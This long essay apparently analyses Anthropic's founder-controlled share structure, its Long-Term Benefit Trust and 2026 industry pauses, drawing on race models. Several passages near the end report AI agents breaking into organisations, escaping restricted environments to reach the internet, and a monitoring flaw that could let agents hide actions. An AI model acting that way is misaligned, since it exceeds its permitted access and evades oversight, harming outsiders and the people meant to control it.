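General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to cast the Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority forms, the Class F vote splits in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore leave the decision to ordinary shareholders.

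The founders also own about 3.2% of the Class A shares each. Since Class A carries 49.9% of the general votes, each founder's ordinary shares are worth about 1.6% of the total. If all seven vote together, they have

50.1% + 7 × 1.6% ≈ 61%

Four founders are enough to direct the Class F vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Their own ordinary shares would bring them to about 56.5% of the total vote, so they would win even if the other three founders and every outside investor voted against them.

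The number of founders needed to direct a majority of the votes could fall as founders leave. The Class F share lapses only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes. Those two might be Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and chair.

The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, and issuing new shares cannot dilute it. At the offer price, their combined holdings were worth about $141 billion. They held 22% of the Class A shares but about 13% of the whole company, which also includes non-voting Class N shares with the same claim on profits. By that broader measure, the seven founders together fall within Bebchuk and Kastiel's 15% limit for a small-minority controller.

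Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of his or her stake. If they all did so today, they would own about 2.6% of the company and still have about 52% of the votes. Suppose they would jointly give up $100 million to protect strangers. With their current stakes, they would accept a delay that cost Anthropic up to about $780 million. After the donations, the limit would be almost $4 billion. They would lose much less of their own money by being cautious, but also much less from an expensive mistake. They might still care about the share price because it would determine how much their charities received.

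### What the trust can do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic says it designed the trust to keep the five trustees free of any financial interest in the company, so they could weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders' interests. The trust first elected one of five directors and gained more seats over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees also receive advance notice of some major board decisions.

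A majority of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust could replace Dario Amodei by electing directors willing to do so. The founders' 50.1% does not let them remove those directors. On paper, Anthropic's chief executive is therefore easier to correct than Musk or Zuckerberg.

Whether the trustees would recognise a dangerous decision is less certain. Lichtenberg lists the four serving in October 2026, when one seat was empty:

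- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

They have experience with large institutions and serious risks, but none is best known for work on AI safety. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

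The trustees also choose directors rather than decide when to release a model. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the board or replace some of its members, which might take too long. The board has a safety and risk committee. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan comes from the drug industry, which must test its products before selling them.

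Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Most Nasdaq companies must fill such a committee with independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most board seats. The trust still makes the final choice of its four directors.

### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter offered two ways to change the trust's powers, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis on the AI Lab Watch blog. One required 75% of the votes of most preferred shares, the kind that early investors usually hold, along with other approvals. The other required 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's own.

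Mowshowitz reports that under the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, but outside shareholders cannot do so alone. The employees' Class E shares are important despite their narrow voting rights because the employees could decide a conflict between the founders and the trust.

Anthropic's staff might side with the trust if they thought the founders had become reckless, though most of OpenAI's employees backed Sam Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees also have a financial interest in the company's success. They could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day of trading, while the co-founders must wait up to a year, according to The Tech Portal. Until they can sell, the founders have less personal reason than their staff to worry about the share price.

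After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at his company, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Investors had good reason to want that assurance, but it is less comforting to anyone who hopes the trust would dismiss a popular chief executive over safety.

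There is a reasonable case for letting somebody overrule the trust. The law professor Jesse Fried criticised a similar arrangement at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board could pursue the company's social mission even though Unilever owned it. He told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do what they wanted and "couldn't easily be removed". In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever, whose market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months.

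Anthropic's trustees would also lose no money of their own if they made an expensive mistake. They could be wrong about safety too, for instance by electing directors who pushed the company to move faster. Letting founders and employees overrule the trustees protects against such errors, but the trustees could also be overruled when they are right.

The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Once most founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, the trust will probably be the strongest force in the company. Anthropic will then have a staggered board, with directors serving three-year terms. Under Anthropic's plan for the possible loss of the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, KSL reports.

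Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as xAI once was. Delaware law lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance profit against the public good if they hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That threshold is far lower than the 3% stake SpaceX requires. But courts defer to informed, disinterested directors in these cases too, so a suit would be hard to win.

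### Whether seven founders are safer than one

Seven people sharing power should catch some of each other's mistakes. Suppose each founder has a 20% chance of misjudging an important question. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least four of the seven are wrong is only about 3%. But if all seven share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, that chance rises to about 12%.

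The founders' judgements are unlikely to be independent. All seven worked at OpenAI before starting Anthropic, and some have known each other for more than a decade. The Straits Times describes them as a close-knit group that has stayed united since the company began. They also all bet that the world is safer if careful people build the most powerful AI than if they leave it to others. If they are wrong, they are unlikely to discover the error by voting among themselves.

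The seven founders do not vote on whether to release a model, because shareholders do not make that decision. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, another of the seven, became that officer the same year. The other founders could object privately, but the Class F share gave them no formal veto.

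The founders clearly recognise the danger, which is the first part of the stewardship test. Their prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic look like a normal business. If he is right, the founders softened their message for investors even though they don't need to obey them.

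### The change to the scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

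A serious argument for the change is that a pause by Anthropic alone might do little except let someone less careful take its place. But under the new policy the promise no longer applies when the race is closest, which is when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

The change counts heavily against Anthropic on the third part of the test, whether leaders bind themselves. Its leaders withdrew their most important promise before the company had any public shareholders, so pressure from such shareholders cannot explain the decision. The previous policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, but this requirement gave the trust no veto, and neither body kept the promise in place.

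Anthropic's defenders have better evidence from the same week. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by treating the company as a supply-chain risk, which endangered far more business than the contract. This was a costly refusal on principle, although it concerned how customers used a model rather than whether Anthropic should build one. The founders also refused before the Class F share existed.

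### The August pauses and what Anthropic promises now

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused, for several weeks, some higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

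Anthropic's pause of several weeks was a meaningful delay for a company with close rivals. But Anthropic stopped only part of its training, and only after its models had harmed outsiders, when it had legal and commercial reasons to act anyway. OpenAI, which has no controlling founder, also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer. The August pauses show that a developer can stop when something has gone wrong, but they are weak evidence that founder control made the difference.

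Anthropic's accounts do not show a large cost either. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to almost $17 billion. It made an operating loss of $567 million, but Rijo attributes this to the cost of renting computing power (*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Any revenue lost through delayed training might show up only in later accounts.

Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but it wants the rest of the slowdown that Amodei called for in September to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. According to Rijo, Anthropic added text about AI safety to the prospectus in November.

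On the day of the listing, Amodei made a promise that sounds stronger than the scaling policy. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He made no exception for a competitor close behind, but he and his colleagues will decide when they are confident enough.

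Holding back a model could be expensive for Anthropic. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power. It owes $69.8 billion of that within a year, or about $1.3 billion a week, whether or not it releases a new model. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing brought in more. The founders could therefore afford to hold back a model for several months, and ordinary shareholders could not vote them out for doing so.

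## Whether insulation from shareholders reduces the pressure to race

Race pressure pushes a developer to move faster or less safely for fear of falling behind. It has many sources besides shareholders, and a founder's votes give him little power over most of them. Anthropic, for example, can lose customers to rivals while it holds back a model, even though shareholders cannot dismiss its founders for the delay.

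### Where the pressure comes from

Rivals are the most direct source of pressure to race. A developer that waits may see another company release a similar model first, and no voting structure prevents that. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The founders of Google and Meta can outvote their other shareholders, yet signatories from those companies described the same pressure as signatories from OpenAI.

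Voting control doesn't stop customers from switching to a better model either. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to users' dislike of several of its models, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

Developers also have to pay for computing power that they ordered years ahead, whether or not a founder controls the company. Anthropic would owe about $8 billion during a six-week delay, at the rate of its payments for the coming year. It could still use the computers to serve existing customers, so the delay would not waste all of that money. OpenAI, which has no controlling founder, had agreed by November 2025 to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and had a $300 billion contract with Oracle, according to MegaObzor's *OpenAI купит сотни тысяч видеокарт NVIDIA*.

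Staff who hold shares lose money if a delay lowers the share price, and they can leave for a faster rival. Voting control weakens this pressure slightly, because employees cannot join with investors to overrule the founder, but they can still resign. Some employees create pressure for safety instead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice. When they gave this reason to the companies they had turned down, those companies usually became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

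Governments fear that China will catch up, so they push developers to hurry. A secure founder may find it easier to defy officials, but he cannot stop them from favouring a faster competitor, so his voting control barely reduces this pressure.

A developer that needs new capital has to satisfy the people who provide it, even if they will have no say in its decisions. Voting control therefore weakens investor pressure much more at a company with plenty of cash than at one that needs to raise money.

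The founder's own ambition is the one pressure that voting control can make worse, because nobody can restrain a founder who is determined to be first. Even a founder with good intentions may want to lead. Amodei believes Anthropic can do more to move rivals towards safer practices if it leads, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### How a race wears down safety

Developers would have reasons to cut corners even if they had no shareholders. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill, *c*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes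 a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

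*s* = μ / (*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | High enmity (*e* = 1) | Moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams raise the danger because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. More hostility between teams raises it because losing to a rival hurts more. The danger falls if skill matters more than cutting corners. With five hostile teams, raising μ, the relative importance of skill, from 1 to 4 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%.

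If every team knows the others' skill, how safe the leader can be depends on its lead in skill, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to be less safe by at least Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e* before overtaking becomes worthwhile. With *e* equal to 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

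Knowing more about rivals can therefore be dangerous. For two hostile teams with μ equal to 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either team's skill, and a 42% risk if both teams know both skills.

The model has no investors, and every team behaves like a founder with complete control, yet the teams still race. Founder control could even increase the danger by making *e* depend on one person's feelings about his competitors. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he feared Google would control AI, which suggests a high *e*. A universal owner with equal stakes in every developer would not care which one won, so its *e* would be close to zero and it would want complete safety, though large funds have not acted this way.

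These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner and let each team choose its level of safety only once. Real developers choose repeatedly and can sometimes win customers by being careful. The model is most useful for showing which changes make a race safer, and those changes do not include removing shareholders.

### What insulation changes

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety delay is worth 25 to a developer, counting the accidents it avoids and the founder's conscience. Against that, the developer would lose 40 in business to rivals and 10 through punishment by shareholders. A hired chief executive compares 25 with 50 and races. A founder with secure votes avoids the shareholder punishment but still compares 25 with 40, so he races too. Insulation changes the decision only if the delay is worth between 40 and 50, in which case the founder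 waits and the hired executive races.

A founder's voting control helps most when rivals have agreed to slow down somewhat, but not enough to persuade a hired chief executive to wait. If an agreement among developers cut the loss to rivals from 40 to 20, the founder would wait, because 20 is less than 25. A hired chief executive would still race, because waiting would bring a total loss of 30. If a stronger agreement cut the loss to rivals to 10, both would wait, and the founder's votes would make no difference.

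### The calls to slow down

The employees' petition said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the request and took it as proof that many people inside the companies were terrified of how quickly automated AI research might advance. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

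In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had just broken into the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

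Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first.

That is roughly what the invented example would predict. Evaluators may find embarrassing problems, but letting them in doesn't by itself give rivals a lead. The steps that would directly slow development were the ones Amodei wanted others to take at the same time. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing down. If everyone slows equally, the leader gives up less than the others because it keeps its lead.

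Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and said the shift towards safety would be worth the cost (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). Musk endorsed the essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers should pause if they found a product unsafe but otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

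Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump also refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Yet his administration had already slowed two developers that summer. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Neither company could use its voting structure to avoid these delays.

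### Who slowed down in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times without a controlling founder. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in in July had forced the company to pause training. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It told teams of AI agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

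InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Altman kept his job, which is fairly good evidence that a chief executive without a majority can halt training for short periods and withhold a product.

The two training pauses are weaker evidence that Altman could pause training before anything had gone wrong. Both followed incidents that exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and loss of trust, and few customers would want a model that exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange at the time, so Altman did not have to worry about a daily share price. Investors and staff had also fought to bring him back in 2023, which probably makes him more secure than most hired chief executives.

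OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

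On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from model-building teams to safety and security work (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Mowshowitz had read the company's October prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, so the delay was more than he had expected.

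This is the strongest example from 2026 of a founder-controlled developer choosing caution. It lasted longer than OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic could extend it. But it applied to one future model and left the current ones on sale, as Rojas notes, so Anthropic lost little revenue at first. The company also faced criticism from people whose opinion it valued. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in the preceding months.

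Shareholders did not punish the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. If the rise reflected what shareholders thought of the delay, the cost that the example sets at 10 was actually zero, and a hired chief executive could have made the same choice. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that its next model was very powerful.

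Rivals were a more obvious danger. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan website Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help build its successor. Anthropic is trying only 14 days. Its shareholders could not remove Amodei for choosing 90, so fear of dismissal does not explain the shorter wait. Fear of falling behind competitors probably does, although a company might also start with a short trial for practical reasons.

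### Whether founders could make a binding agreement

When rivals are the main obstacle, founder control would be more valuable if it helped developers slow down together. A founder can promise a delay without persuading his investors. He may also have more reason to keep the promise, because he expects to stay in charge longer.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agreement is worth 10 a year to each company, and that breaking it brings 30 at once but ends the agreement. A hired chief executive who expects to stay for two years, and cares only about the company's gains in that time, breaks it because keeping it would bring only 20. A founder who expects to stay for ten years keeps it, since it is worth 100 over that period. The founder's advantage disappears if the first company to break the agreement could win the whole race, because the prize might then be worth far more than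 100.

A patient founder can still change his mind about a commitment, as Anthropic's leaders did about their unconditional promise to pause, or refuse to join one. In September, Altman, who had no voting majority, was the only other leader of a major developer to match Amodei's specific commitment. Musk and Zuckerberg, who had the most secure control, did not respond with such a commitment. Three people are too few to prove a rule, but their responses don't suggest that founders find it easier to agree.

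Some obstacles to coordination are the same for every kind of leader. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Developers also have to check that the others are keeping their word. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given their new evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

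They would also need a common measure of progress. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

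A law would solve the enforcement problem within one country, and it would bind founders and hired executives alike. Amodei now wants legislation to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times had called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

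### Whether new capital gives investors their influence back

Investors without votes still decide what they will pay for new shares. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and wants to raise $50 billion, but investors dislike a safety delay and will invest only at an $800 billion valuation. The new shareholders then get 5.9% of the company instead of 4.8%. The existing owners lose about $12 billion, and a founder with a 13% stake bears about $1.5 billion of that.

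A founder could accept such a loss if he thought the delay was important. If the company had to raise $500 billion on the same terms, the existing owners would lose about $77 billion, and investors might refuse to provide that much at any price. Investors therefore regain some of the influence they lost with their votes when the company needs new capital. How much they regain depends on how badly it needs the money, as Travis Kalanick found at Uber.

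Anthropic is not in that position yet. But even with the proceeds of its listing, its cash would cover only about a quarter of its roughly $895 billion in commitments, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing power. He puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Unless revenue grows very quickly, it will probably have to borrow or sell more shares. New shares would not dilute the founders' votes, so new investors could influence them only by setting terms or refusing to invest.

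Those investors would push Anthropic to race only if they thought speed would make them more money. Its prospectus gave them reason to think so by describing a plan to use AI to build better AI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI had likewise raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development before Musk endorsed a slower pace. A founder who raises money by promising rapid progress will find it harder to raise more from the same investors after slowing down.

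Zuckerberg depends less on investors' money than Musk or Anthropic's founders do, so his voting control gives him more freedom to slow down, but he does not believe the industry needs to.
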